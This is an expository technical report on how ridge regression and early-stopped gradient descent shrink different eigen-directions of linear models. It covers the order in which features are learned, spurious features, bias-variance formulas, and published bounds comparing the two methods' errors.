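# Ridge regularisation and early stopping: how each controls which features a linear model learns first

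## What are ridge regularisation and early stopping, and what does it mean to learn a feature first?

Ridge regularisation and early stopping both keep a statistical model from fitting its training data too closely. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the model's weights to the error that training minimises. Early stopping ends training before the algorithm has finished reducing the error. On linear models the two give similar results, because both first fit the patterns along which the inputs vary most, and only later those along which they vary less. This order matters when some inputs predict the label only by association, because a model trained with either method may depend on those inputs more, or less, than a fully fitted one.

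### An object and its background

Take a collection of photographs, some of boats and some of other things. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, use this example: a blue background often accompanies a boat, although blueness does not make anything a boat. Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, x₁ for how boat-like the object in the foreground looks and x₂ for how blue the background is. A linear model predicts the label with a weighted sum, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and training consists of choosing the weights β₁ and β₂. (Subtracting the average from every input and label removes the need for a constant term.)

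The inputs for n photographs form a table X with one row per photograph, the labels form a list y, and the weights form a list β. The squared loss, (1/n)‖y − Xβ‖², is the average squared gap between label and prediction. The least-squares weights are those that minimise this loss.

The object is a core feature, meaning that it determines the label even when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data only because it correlates with the object. Bombari and Mondelli formalise this by making the label depend only on the core feature, so the background adds no information about the label once the object is known. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead classifies features by whether their relation to the label stays the same between training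 and test data. The two definitions usually pick out the same inputs, but if boats appeared against blue in every test set, the background would be spurious under the first definition and not under the second. This report uses the first definition.

Problems arise with shifted test data, where the correlation between core and spurious features differs from that in training, as with boats in a dry dock or trucks on a seafront. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

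Large image models have the same weakness with backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, edited 50 images from each of 33 object classes to place every object on 20 backgrounds. The accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, fell by about 24 points on average, but some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dependence in newer models that answer questions about pictures.

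However, a fall in accuracy is only a loose measure of the problem, because mistakes can have other causes. When Agarwal and colleagues traced CLIP's mistakes on ordinary photographs to regions of the image, they attributed only about 9% to the background and far more to confusion between look-alike classes. In a linear model, reliance on a feature, meaning how much the output depends on it, can be measured more cleanly from the feature's weight. Bombari and Mondelli instead keep the blue background, replace the object with an unrelated one such as a truck, and measure the covariance between the model's output and the original photograph's label. In the two-input example, this equals β₂ times the covariance between background and label, so it is zero for a model that puts no weight on the background.

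### The two methods

Even without any shift, label noise can cause problems for least squares. Label noise is random error in the labels, which occurs here because people mislabel photographs. It does little harm when a model has two weights and thousands of photographs, but a model with many weights can fit these errors. This is called overfitting, and it means that the training loss keeps falling while predictions on new data get worse.

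Gradient descent, the usual way of training large models, makes the process visible. It starts with every weight at zero and repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With step size ε, step k is

β⁽ᵏ⁾ = β⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + (ε/n) Xᵀ(y − Xβ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, ran a version of this procedure on 100 noisy observations of a simple V-shaped curve. The distance between the fitted curve and the true one shrank until about step 20 and then grew, as further steps fitted the noise. (Their model could draw flexible curves, but the loss was the same squared loss.)

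Early stopping means keeping the weights from near the bottom of that dip. The training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so 20 steps of size 0.25 give t = 5. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves t unchanged and gives nearly the same weights. In the limit of infinitely small steps, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion called gradient flow. Gradient flow is easier to analyse, and gradient descent follows it closely when the steps are small enough.

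Ridge regression instead changes the quantity to minimise, to

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the price of making them large. The answer has a closed form, β = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, so no iteration is necessary.

λ and t run in opposite directions. A large λ restrains the model strongly, and so does a small t. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, pair them by the rule λ = 1/t, which makes the methods behave alike without making them identical. The pairing depends on how one writes the losses. Here gradient descent works on half the squared loss, (1/2n)‖y − Xβ‖², and the half cancels a factor of two in the gradient. Under heavy restraint both methods then return roughly the same weights, Xᵀy/n multiplied by t or by 1/λ. Other authors scale things differently.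 The original papers on ridge regression use a constant k that equals nλ, so k = 50 with 1,000 photographs is λ = 0.05 in the present notation.

Many modern models are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than training examples. Least squares then has no single solution. If the training set is one photograph with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and label 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all fit it exactly, as do infinitely many others. The shortest of these vectors is (½, ½), the minimum-norm solution, which gives object and background equal weight. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes that gradient descent on an overparameterised linear model converges to the minimum-norm solution. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of those inputs, and the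 minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of that form. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as λ shrinks to zero.

Statisticians divide such methods into explicit and implicit regularisation. *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini, 2025) defines explicit regularisation as changing the learning objective with a penalty or constraint, and implicit regularisation as working through the optimisation procedure. Ridge is explicit and early stopping is implicit. The term "implicit" is a little misleading, since someone has to choose the stopping time as deliberately as the penalty. It means that the regularisation does not appear in the loss function. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a method for recovering implicit regularisation, including on early-stopped least squares, where theory already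 shows that it takes the form of a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and weakens as training continues.

Researchers also use "implicit regularisation" to mean the tendency of training without early stopping to move towards the minimum-norm solution. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) distinguishes this effect, which concerns the limit of training, from the effect of stopping after a finite number of steps. Both apply to an overparameterised model that is stopped early.

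### Where the methods came from

Ridge regression came out of work on correlated inputs. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, showed that the expected squared distance between the least-squares weights and the true ones equals the noise variance multiplied by the sum of 1/eigenvalue over the eigenvalues of XᵀX. A single small eigenvalue makes this sum large. For two inputs with correlation 0.9, scaled so that XᵀX is their correlation matrix, the sum is about 10.5, against 2 for uncorrelated inputs. Hoerl had proposed in 1962 adding a small constant to the diagonal of XᵀX to keep the weights from becoming too large. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive constant always reduces the expected squared error of the weights. The name "ridge" comes from the method's mathematical resemblance to Hoerl's earlier way of portraying quadratic response functions. They also proposed the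 "ridge trace", a plot of the weights as the constant varies, which treats the solutions as a path rather than a single estimate.

Early stopping has roots in applied mathematics. Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, studied an iterative method for solving integral equations in which small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. The basic form of the method is gradient descent on a squared loss. Strand analysed how the iteration responds to each of the equation's singular functions, which correspond to the directions discussed below, and how to adjust that response.

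Neural-network researchers arrived at early stopping through experiments. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1989), Morgan and Bourlard trained networks of several sizes to sort 64 noisy points into 16 classes. Between 5,000 and 10,000 passes through the data, their largest network's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 91.1% on the training points but fell from 40.5% to 28.1% on fresh test points. They recommended stopping training when performance on held-out data no longer improved.

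Friedman and Popescu (2004), in *Gradient Directed Regularization*, then plotted the two methods' paths on the same axes and found them "very similar". The weights were nearly identical along most of the paths and diverged slightly towards the unregularised end. Ali and colleagues count them among the first to make the link explicit. Theorists have since made the link precise and found its limits, and Wu and colleagues have shown that one method can outperform the other by a wide margin.

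### What comes first

With early stopping, "first" refers to time, because gradient descent updates the weights step by step. Ridge regression has no such sequence, since each λ defines a separate problem that can be solved independently. The order comes from arranging the solutions by decreasing λ, from λ = ∞, where every weight is zero, to λ = 0, where ridge coincides with least squares. Saying that ridge "learns" one pattern before another means that the first pattern enters the solution at a higher λ.

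Under gradient descent, a linear model starts learning all the patterns at once but learns some faster than others, so "first" does not refer to a separate stage. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports something similar for neural networks. They do not always learn the spurious feature before turning to the core one, and correction methods that assume this order can fail completely when it doesn't hold.

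Both methods put directions in order, and a direction is usually a mixture of features rather than a single feature. Each direction is an eigenvector of the feature covariance matrix, and the mixtures are uncorrelated with one another. A direction's eigenvalue s is the variance of the data along it. If object and background each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the directions are their sum, with s = 1.9, and their difference, with s = 0.1, each scaled to length one. The sum is large when a boat-like object appears against blue, while the difference is large only in the unusual photographs, the boat in dry dock and the truck by the sea. Those photographs show which of the two inputs matters.

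Friedman and Popescu use two inputs with this covariance and least-squares weights of 2 and 1. The formulas for ridge regularisation and early stopping give the following weights as the penalty decreases or training continues.

| Restraint | Gradient flow: β₁, β₂ | Ridge: β₁, β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1, λ = 10 | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.24, 0.23 |
| t = 1, λ = 1 | 1.32, 1.23 | 1.03, 0.94 |
| t = 10, λ = 0.1 | 1.82, 1.18 | 1.68, 1.18 |
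| none (t = ∞, λ = 0) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

In both columns the two weights rise together, so neither feature is learned before the other. This happens because both methods fit the sum early, and the weights separate only once the methods start to fit the difference. The second weight rises above its final value of 1 before coming back down. Friedman and Popescu describe this as a tendency, a little stronger in gradient descent than in ridge, to shrink the weights of correlated inputs towards a common value.

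When features are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, each direction is a single feature, so the methods order features directly. The order still depends on units. Recording blueness on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies its variance by 10,000 and makes the model learn it first. Analysts often rescale every input to variance 1 for this reason, but rescaling does not remove correlations. Both inputs in the table already have variance 1, and their weights still rise together.

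## How does each method decide which directions to fit?

Both methods work on directions rather than individual features, so training splits into a separate problem for each direction. Each problem has one unknown and can be solved in a few lines of algebra for either method.

### One direction at a time

Let v be a unit eigenvector of XᵀX/n and s its eigenvalue. Any weight vector β is a linear combination of these eigenvectors, and the coordinate b = vᵀβ is the coefficient of v in that combination. For the two photograph inputs, the coordinates are (β₁ + β₂)/√2 for the sum and (β₁ − β₂)/√2 for the difference.

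Because the directions are uncorrelated with one another, the squared loss splits into separate terms. If b̂ is the least-squares value of a coordinate, then

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² = constant + Σ s(b − b̂)²,

where the sum runs over the directions and the constant is the loss that remains after a full least-squares fit. Each term is a parabola with its lowest point at b̂ and a steepness set by s. Moving a low-variance coordinate away from b̂ therefore raises the loss only slightly.

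The ridge penalty splits in the same way, since ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. Ridge regression minimises s(b − b̂)² + λb² along each direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives s(b − b̂) + λb = 0, and so

b = [s/(s + λ)] b̂.

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) describes ridge regression as projecting the labels onto the directions, then shrinking the components along low-variance directions most.

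Gradient descent works on half the squared loss, whose slope along a direction is s(b − b̂). A step of size ε changes b to b + εs(b̂ − b), which multiplies the remaining gap b̂ − b by 1 − εs. The gap equals b̂ at the start, because the weights start at zero. After k steps it is (1 − εs)ᵏb̂, so

b = [1 − (1 − εs)ᵏ] b̂.

To get gradient flow, take t/ε steps and let ε shrink to zero. The factor (1 − εs)^(t/ε) then approaches exp(−ts), which leaves

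b = [1 − exp(−ts)] b̂.

These shrinkage factors produce the table of weights for the two photograph inputs. The least-squares weights of 2 and 1 have coordinates 3/√2 along the sum and 1/√2 along the difference. At t = 1, gradient flow has fitted 85% of the sum (s = 1.9) and 9.5% of the difference (s = 0.1), so the background weight is (3 × 0.85 − 1 × 0.095)/2 ≈ 1.23. This is above its final value of 1 because the difference, which lowers the weight, is still mostly unfitted.

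The step size can vary. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, derive the exact solution for any sequence of step sizes. The remaining gap is then the product of the factors 1 − εs, one for each step. When the steps are small, this product is close to exp(−ts), where t is the sum of the step sizes, and Raskutti and colleagues tune this running sum. Sonthalia and colleagues also allow a nonzero starting point, which makes each coordinate a weighted average of its starting value and b̂.

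If the step size ε is large enough that εs exceeds 1, the coordinate jumps past b̂ at every step. If εs exceeds 2, the jumps grow and training diverges. Ali and colleagues keep ε below 1/s for the largest eigenvalue s when they compare gradient descent with gradient flow. The highest-variance direction therefore limits the step size, and a full fit takes as many steps as the lowest-variance direction needs.

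### The order and its sharpness

The next table shows the fraction of the least-squares fit that each method keeps along three directions. The last column uses 20 steps of size 0.05, which also gives t = 1.

| Eigenvalue s | Ridge, λ = 1 | Gradient flow, t = 1 | Gradient descent, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Gradient flow fits 63% of a direction with eigenvalue s by time 1/s, so it learns the sum of object and background at about t = 0.5 and the difference at about t = 10. Ridge regression keeps half of the fit along that direction once λ has fallen to s. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, use the same reasoning to estimate how long training takes to minimise the training loss, which in the present notation is roughly 1/s for the smallest nonzero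 eigenvalue. The weight along a direction with zero eigenvalue never changes, because the training data do not vary along it.

When λ = 1/t, the two methods fit weak directions almost equally, because both factors are close to ts when ts is small. They differ more on strong directions. At ts = 10, ridge regression leaves out 9% of the fit, while gradient flow leaves out about 0.005%. To fit 90% of one direction and 10% of another, ridge regression requires the larger eigenvalue to be 81 times the smaller, while gradient flow requires a ratio of about 22. Early stopping therefore separates strong directions from weak ones more sharply.

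Ridge separates strong and weak directions less sharply than early stopping because it is equivalent to averaging over many stopping times. Suppose many copies of gradient flow stop at random times drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. The average of their weights is exactly the ridge solution, since averaging 1 − exp(−ts) over those times gives s/(s + λ). Some copies stop before fully fitting even the strong directions, and others run long enough to fit part of the weak ones. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, obtains the same average from a single run whose weights are reset to zero at random times, at an average rate of λ. If the resets come at fixed intervals instead, the average no longer matches ridge at every eigenvalue.

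Principal component regression has a sharper cut-off than either method. It runs least squares on the highest-variance directions and drops the rest, so its shrinkage factors are all 1 or 0. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) treats early stopping as a smooth version of this cut-off and sums the shrinkage factors to get an effective number of directions. For the three directions in the table, the sum is 1.73 under gradient flow and 1.50 under ridge regression. In the paper's experiments, early stopping and principal component regression predicted about equally well, which suggests that the sharpness of the cut-off often matters little for prediction.

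### What sets the speed

The labels appear in these formulas only through b̂, which equals the covariance between direction and label divided by s. The labels determine where a coordinate ends up, but the fraction of the gap that remains at time t is exp(−ts) whatever the labels are. A direction's learning speed therefore "depends only on the eigenvalue", in Advani and Saxe's words.

If the photographs stay the same but the labels change so that the least-squares weights become 1 and −1, the label depends entirely on the difference between the two features, not on their sum. Gradient flow still fits the difference just as slowly as before. The weights are 0.10 and −0.10 at t = 1, and only 0.63 and −0.63 at t = 10.

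A coordinate moves faster in absolute terms when its direction is strongly related to the label. Its initial speed is s × b̂, the covariance between direction and label, so a weak direction with a very large b̂ can change the weights early on. But the weak direction's coordinate still has most of its distance left to cover when a strong direction's coordinate has almost reached its final value.

This independence from the labels is particular to models with a single layer of weights. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied linear networks with a hidden layer, where the output is still a weighted sum of the inputs but each effective weight is a product of two trained ones. They used uncorrelated inputs with equal variances, for which a single-layer model learns every direction at the same rate. Their networks learned each pattern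 in a time inversely proportional to the strength of its correlation with the output. The order in which a single-layer model learns therefore does not reliably predict the order in a deeper one.

Since the speed depends on variance, it also depends on units, as with the two scales for blueness. When features are correlated, changing the units also changes the directions. If the analyst multiplies blueness by 10 in the photograph example, the leading direction changes from an even mixture of object and background to almost entirely background, with coefficients of about 0.09 on object and 1.00 on background, and its eigenvalue is about 101. Full least squares would make the same predictions as before, because its weight on blueness would shrink by a factor of 10. Ridge regression and early stopping would make different predictions, and the effect on a spurious feature can be large.

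Features that take only the values 0 and 1 have the same problem, even though they seem to have no units to choose. If a proportion q of the examples have the value 1, the variance is q − q². Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that ridge regression therefore shrinks rare features more than common ones. Suppose a feature records whether a chest X-ray contains a metal token, and is uncorrelated with the other inputs. If the token appears in half of the images, the variance is 0.25, and ridge regression with λ = 0.1 keeps 71% of the feature's fit. If it appears in 1% of them, the variance is about 0.01 and ridge keeps 9%. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the difference, but Larsson and Wallin found that it also makes the estimated weights noisier.

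### Noise removed and signal lost

That extra noise is the reason to hold back low-variance directions. Suppose the labels equal Xβ₀ plus noise of variance σ², where β₀ contains the true weights, and let a = vᵀβ₀ be the true coordinate along a direction v. The least-squares coordinate b̂ has mean a and variance σ²/(ns). This variance is large when s is small, because the data vary too little along v to give a precise estimate of the slope.

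A method that keeps a fraction g of b̂ has an expected squared error along that direction of

(1 − g)²a² + g²σ²/(ns).

The first term, the squared bias, measures the signal that shrinkage removes. The second, the variance, measures the noise that stays in the fit. Substituting the two shrinkage factors gives the formulas that Ali and colleagues derive.

| Method | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
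| Gradient flow | a² exp(−2ts) | (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−ts))²/s |
| Ridge | a² λ²/(s + λ)² | (σ²/n) s/(s + λ)² |

Adding the squared bias and the variance over all directions gives the expected squared distance between the fitted and true weights. Increasing the training time t or decreasing the penalty λ reduces the bias but increases the variance, so a good choice of t or λ balances the two. Ali and colleagues also use these expressions to bound the ratio of the two methods' errors.

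Hoerl and Kennard showed that as λ rises from zero, the variance falls immediately while the squared bias stays flat at first, so a small amount of shrinkage adds very little bias. The variance initially falls at a rate of 2σ²/n multiplied by the sum of 1/s² over the directions. In the photograph example, the difference direction contributes 361 times as much to this fall as the sum direction, because its eigenvalue is 19 times smaller.

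Suppose that the object alone determines the label, with true weights of 1 and 0, so a² = 0.5 along both directions. Suppose also that there are ten photographs and the noise has variance 1, so σ²/n = 0.1. Least squares then has an expected squared error of 1.00 along the difference and 0.05 along the sum. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 halves the estimate along the difference, which reduces its variance from 1.00 to 0.25 and adds a squared bias of 0.125. The expected squared error along the difference falls to about 0.38, and the error along the sum barely changes.

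The same penalty increases the error when the low-variance direction carries a stronger signal. If a were 2 along the difference, halving the coordinate would add a squared bias of 1.00, and the error would rise from 1.00 to 1.25. Hoerl and Kennard worked out the best penalty for each direction separately, which is σ²/(na²) in the present notation. This penalty doesn't depend on the eigenvalue, so a direction with a strong signal needs only a small penalty, however low its variance. Ordinary ridge regression uses one λ for all directions and shrinks the low-variance ones most, even when their signal is strong.

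Similar reasoning applies to prediction error. To measure it on the training inputs, Ali and colleagues multiply each term by s. Every fully fitted direction then adds the same amount of noise, σ²/n, but contributes a signal of sa². A low-variance direction therefore improves the predictions less than other directions do, unless its a is unusually large.

Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, show how this can make a signal detectable for only a limited period of training. They analysed a linear model with many outputs and a single true pattern hidden in noise. In one case, half of the directions had an eigenvalue of 1 and the other half had an eigenvalue of 0.01. For patterns of intermediate strength, the fast directions made the pattern detectable in the learned weights, and noise from the slow directions later hid it again. When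 all eigenvalues were equal, a pattern that became detectable stayed detectable. This result concerns detectability rather than the size of the error. By the formulas above, stopping early can reduce the error even when all eigenvalues are equal, because it shrinks the noise along with the signal.

Low-variance directions can carry an important signal, though how often they do is an empirical question. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) collected several cases. One concerns the height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport, which depends on humidity and therefore on the gap between air temperature and dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures rise and fall together, so the gap varies little. In data from 1966 to 1973 that also included sea-surface temperature, the direction closest to this gap accounted for only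 0.4% of the total variance but was easily the best predictor. If the three inputs each had variance 1, that direction would have s = 0.012, and gradient flow would need a time of about 80 to learn it. Jolliffe's other examples come from chemical engineering, monsoon forecasting and economics, and in two of them a useful direction accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance.

Jolliffe chose these cases to refute a rule of thumb, so they show that the problem occurs in ordinary data but not how common it is. *On principal components and regression*, however, notes that labels are often highly correlated with the leading directions, even without an apparent logical reason, and offers a probabilistic explanation. Holding back low-variance directions is therefore a reasonable default when nothing else is known about the data. It is less reasonable when there is a spurious feature, because the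 direction that separates object from background has only 5% of the variance in the photograph example.

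## How close are the two methods to being equivalent?

Ridge regularisation and early stopping usually return different weights, because no single ridge penalty reproduces early stopping along directions of different variance, but their errors are closer. At λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights. With the best λ and t, the average gap in error is below 8% if the true weights favour no direction.

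### The same weights

Ridge regression with penalty q matches gradient flow along a single direction if s/(s + q) = 1 − exp(−ts). Solving for q gives

q = s/(exp(ts) − 1).

This penalty depends on s, so each direction needs its own. In the photograph example, the required penalties are as follows.

| Training time | Penalty on the sum (s = 1.9) | Penalty on the difference (s = 0.1) | 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
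| t = 0.1 | 9.08 | 9.95 | 10 |
| t = 1 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1 |
| t = 10 | 0.00000001 | 0.058 | 0.1 |

The ridge penalty that matches early stopping in a direction with variance s is always below 1/t and approaches 1/t as s shrinks to zero, so the usual choice of λ = 1/t is accurate only for directions with small variance. A single penalty can match early stopping exactly only when the variance is the same in every direction in which the data vary, and that penalty is still below 1/t. If that variance is 1, stopping at t = 1 gives the same weights as ridge regression with λ = 0.58.

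Ali and colleagues collect the separate penalties into a matrix. Let the columns of V be the directions and let S be the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. The weights at time t are then the unique minimiser of

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + βᵀQ_tβ, where Q_t = V S(exp(tS) − I)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This is generalised ridge regression, with a different penalty strength for each direction. For the two photograph inputs at t = 1, the penalty works out as

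0.33(β₁² + β₂²) + 0.31(β₁ − β₂)².

The first term is an ordinary ridge penalty, and the second pulls the two weights together. This explains why Friedman and Popescu saw gradient descent shrink the weights of correlated inputs towards a common value a little more than ridge did. The second term also shrinks the difference in weights that a model needs to favour the object over the background.

Gradient descent with finite steps has the same property. Ali and colleagues prove this for a constant step size, and Sonthalia and colleagues extend it to any sequence of step sizes, provided that the weights start at zero. If a fraction r of the least-squares fit is still missing along a direction, the matching penalty for that direction is sr/(1 − r). The proof requires only that r is not 1 along any direction in which the data vary. In an overparameterised model, the generalised ridge problem can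 have many solutions, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest norm.

The extension covers some schedules that behave quite differently from gradient flow. In the photograph example, a single step of size 0.8 takes the sum coordinate to 1.52 times its least-squares value, so r is −0.52 and the matching penalty is −0.65. A negative penalty enlarges a coordinate instead of shrinking it. Sonthalia and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding that the best ridge penalty can be negative.

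Step sizes that shrink too quickly act as a permanent penalty. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, gradient descent never fits more than 9.7% of the difference. The weights it approaches solve a generalised ridge problem with a penalty of 0.93 on the difference. Raskutti and colleagues exclude such schedules by requiring the sum of the step sizes to grow without limit.

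Ordinary ridge regression is harder to express as early stopping. With λ = 1, it matches gradient flow stopped at t = 0.56 along the sum and at t = 0.95 along the difference, so no single stopping time reproduces it. Sonthalia and colleagues show that one step of gradient descent gives the exact ridge solution if each direction has its own step size, 1/(s + λ). They use separate settings for each direction to compare the methods, not as a practical way to train, since anyone who has computed the directions could solve the ridge problem directly.

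A more recent paper, *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026), gives an exact equivalence with a single penalty strength, λ, but uses an unusual penalty, λ times the squared length of the path the weights have travelled during training. Travelling further lengthens the path, so the penalty's gradient points along the direction of travel, and the penalty slows the weights without changing their direction. They follow the same path as in unpenalised training and stop where 2λ times the path length equals the size of the loss gradient.

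Whittle and colleagues state the result for overparameterised models, but the same argument works for ordinary least squares. In the photograph example, where the least-squares weights are 2 and 1, a path-length penalty with λ = 0.34 stops training at t = 1, when the weights are 1.32 and 1.23. The equivalence is exact, but it depends on measuring length along the path that gradient flow takes. If any path were allowed, the shortest one from zero to a given weight vector would be a straight line, and the penalty would become λ‖β‖², giving ordinary ridge regression. For the same λ, ridge gives weights of 1.39 and 1.16. The path-length penalty is therefore another way to describe early stopping, and it doesn't make the two methods' weights agree.

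### Similar errors at λ = 1/t

The two methods can be about equally accurate even when their weights differ. Ali and colleagues prove that at λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights. The bound holds at every training time t, for any inputs and any true weights. It assumes only that the label noise has mean zero and constant variance and is uncorrelated across examples.

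The proof compares the methods one direction at a time. Let x = ts. Gradient flow leaves a fraction exp(−x) of the least-squares fit missing, and ridge regression leaves 1/(1 + x). Two inequalities hold for every x ≥ 0:

exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x)

1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985 × x/(1 + x).

The first holds because exp(x) is at least 1 + x. It means gradient flow leaves out no more of the signal than ridge does, so its squared bias is no larger.

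The second compares the fractions the two methods keep. Ali and colleagues found the constant, 1.2985, by numerically maximising the ratio of gradient flow's fraction to ridge's. The ratio peaks at x ≈ 1.79, where gradient flow keeps 83% and ridge keeps 64%. Variance is proportional to the square of the fraction kept, so gradient flow's variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times ridge's.

Along each direction, early stopping's squared bias is no larger than ridge's, and its variance is at most 1.69 times as large. The sum of the two is therefore at most 1.69 times the ridge error in each direction, and so also in total. The same bound holds for prediction error on the training inputs, which multiplies both methods' terms in each direction by the same factor s.

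The actual gap is usually smaller, and either method can have the lower error. In the earlier case of ten photographs, with noise variance 1 and true weights of 1 and 0, the expected squared error at t = 1 and λ = 1 is 0.47 for early stopping and 0.50 for ridge. At t = 10 and λ = 0.1, it is 0.52 for early stopping and 0.42 for ridge, a ratio of 1.23. The ratio would reach 1.69 only if the error came entirely from noise, in directions with ts close to 1.79.

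The theorem limits how much worse early stopping can be than ridge, but no similar bound holds in the other direction. For example, without label noise, at ts = 10, ridge has a squared bias of about 0.8% of the squared signal, which is about four million times that of gradient flow.

Ali and colleagues also show that ridge cannot be better for every set of true weights. Suppose the noise is normal and the true coordinates are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/(nq), where q is the penalty that matches gradient flow. Gradient flow stopped at time t then has a lower average error than any other method, so no other method can do at least as well for every set of true weights.

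For the photographs at t = 1, this distribution has 2.8 times as much variance along the sum as along the difference. Ridge regression has the lowest average error when this variance is equal in every direction. So early stopping suits problems where the signal lies mainly in high-variance directions, and ridge suits problems where the signal isn't concentrated there.

### Similar errors at the best setting

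In practice, an analyst chooses λ or t to make the error small, so the lowest error each method can reach matters more than the comparison at λ = 1/t. Ali and colleagues compare these lowest errors on average over true weights with no preferred direction. The p true weights are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance r²/p, so r² is the average squared length of the weight vector.

Assuming that the average signal strength is the same in every direction favours ridge. Hoerl and Kennard's best penalty for a direction, σ²/(na²), depends on the signal strength along it, so under this assumption the single penalty λ = σ²p/(nr²) suits every direction. No choice of t then gives early stopping a lower average error than ridge with its best penalty.

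Ali and colleagues show that early stopping's lowest average error is at most 1.2147 times ridge's lowest, a bound they get by stopping at t = 1/λ for the best λ. Sheng and Ali (2022), in *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, reduce the constant to 1.0786 by allowing a different pairing of t and λ. Their bound is smallest at about t = 0.46/λ, less than half the usual training time. Stopping at t = 1/λ is convenient for proofs, but it can mean training for too long when the aim is to match the best ridge fit.

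With the ten photographs, the best ridge penalty is λ = 0.2, which gives an error of 0.381. The best stopping time is about t = 4, which gives an error of 0.386. The error from early stopping is therefore 1.3% higher than the error from ridge when both methods use their best settings, compared with 23% higher at t = 10 and λ = 0.1.

Ali and colleagues found similarly small gaps in a larger simulation. The simulation used 500 examples and 1,000 uncorrelated normal features, each with variance 1. The noise variance and the average squared length of the true weights were both 1. They calculated the average errors from exact formulas at 200 settings of λ and t, spaced evenly on a log scale between 2⁻¹⁰ and 2¹⁰.

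| Comparison | Error of early stopping divided by error of ridge |
|---|---|
| Largest ratio with λ = 1/t | 1.2164 |
| Each method at its lowest error | 1.0036 |
| Largest ratio with weight vectors of equal length | 1.0050 |

The features are uncorrelated in the population, but random variation in a sample of this size spreads the nonzero eigenvalues from about 0.17 to 5.8, so the two methods shrink the corresponding directions differently. The other 500 of the 1,000 directions have an eigenvalue of zero. Both methods leave the weights at zero in those directions and have the same error there, which brings the ratio of their errors closer to 1.

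*The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Models*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, includes a simulation with 1,000 examples and 500 features, which therefore had no directions of this kind. The largest ratio at λ = 1/t was 1.37. Ali and colleagues also tried data of this shape, along with non-normal features and features with a correlation of 0.5, and report broadly similar results.

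No one has yet proved that the two methods agree closely when their weight vectors have equal length, but the photograph example suggests why they do. With least-squares weights of 2 and 1, ridge at λ = 1 gives a much shorter vector than early stopping at t = 1. Ridge at λ = 0.34 gives almost the same length as early stopping, and its weights of 1.39 and 1.16 are much closer to the early-stopped weights of 1.32 and 1.23. The sum of the two weights accounts for most of the length, so matching the length makes the methods agree closely on the sum.

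Raskutti and colleagues had already connected the lowest errors of the two methods for kernel regression, which fits flexible curves. In kernel regression, a kernel matrix replaces the feature covariance matrix, and its eigenvalues replace s. The ridge penalty measures the complexity of the curve.

With high probability, the average squared error of early stopping at the training inputs is provably at most 4/(et), or about 1.47/t, for times t up to a cutoff. The corresponding bound for kernel ridge regression is 2λ, for penalties λ down to a cutoff. Setting λ = 1/t makes the ridge bound 2/t, so the two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

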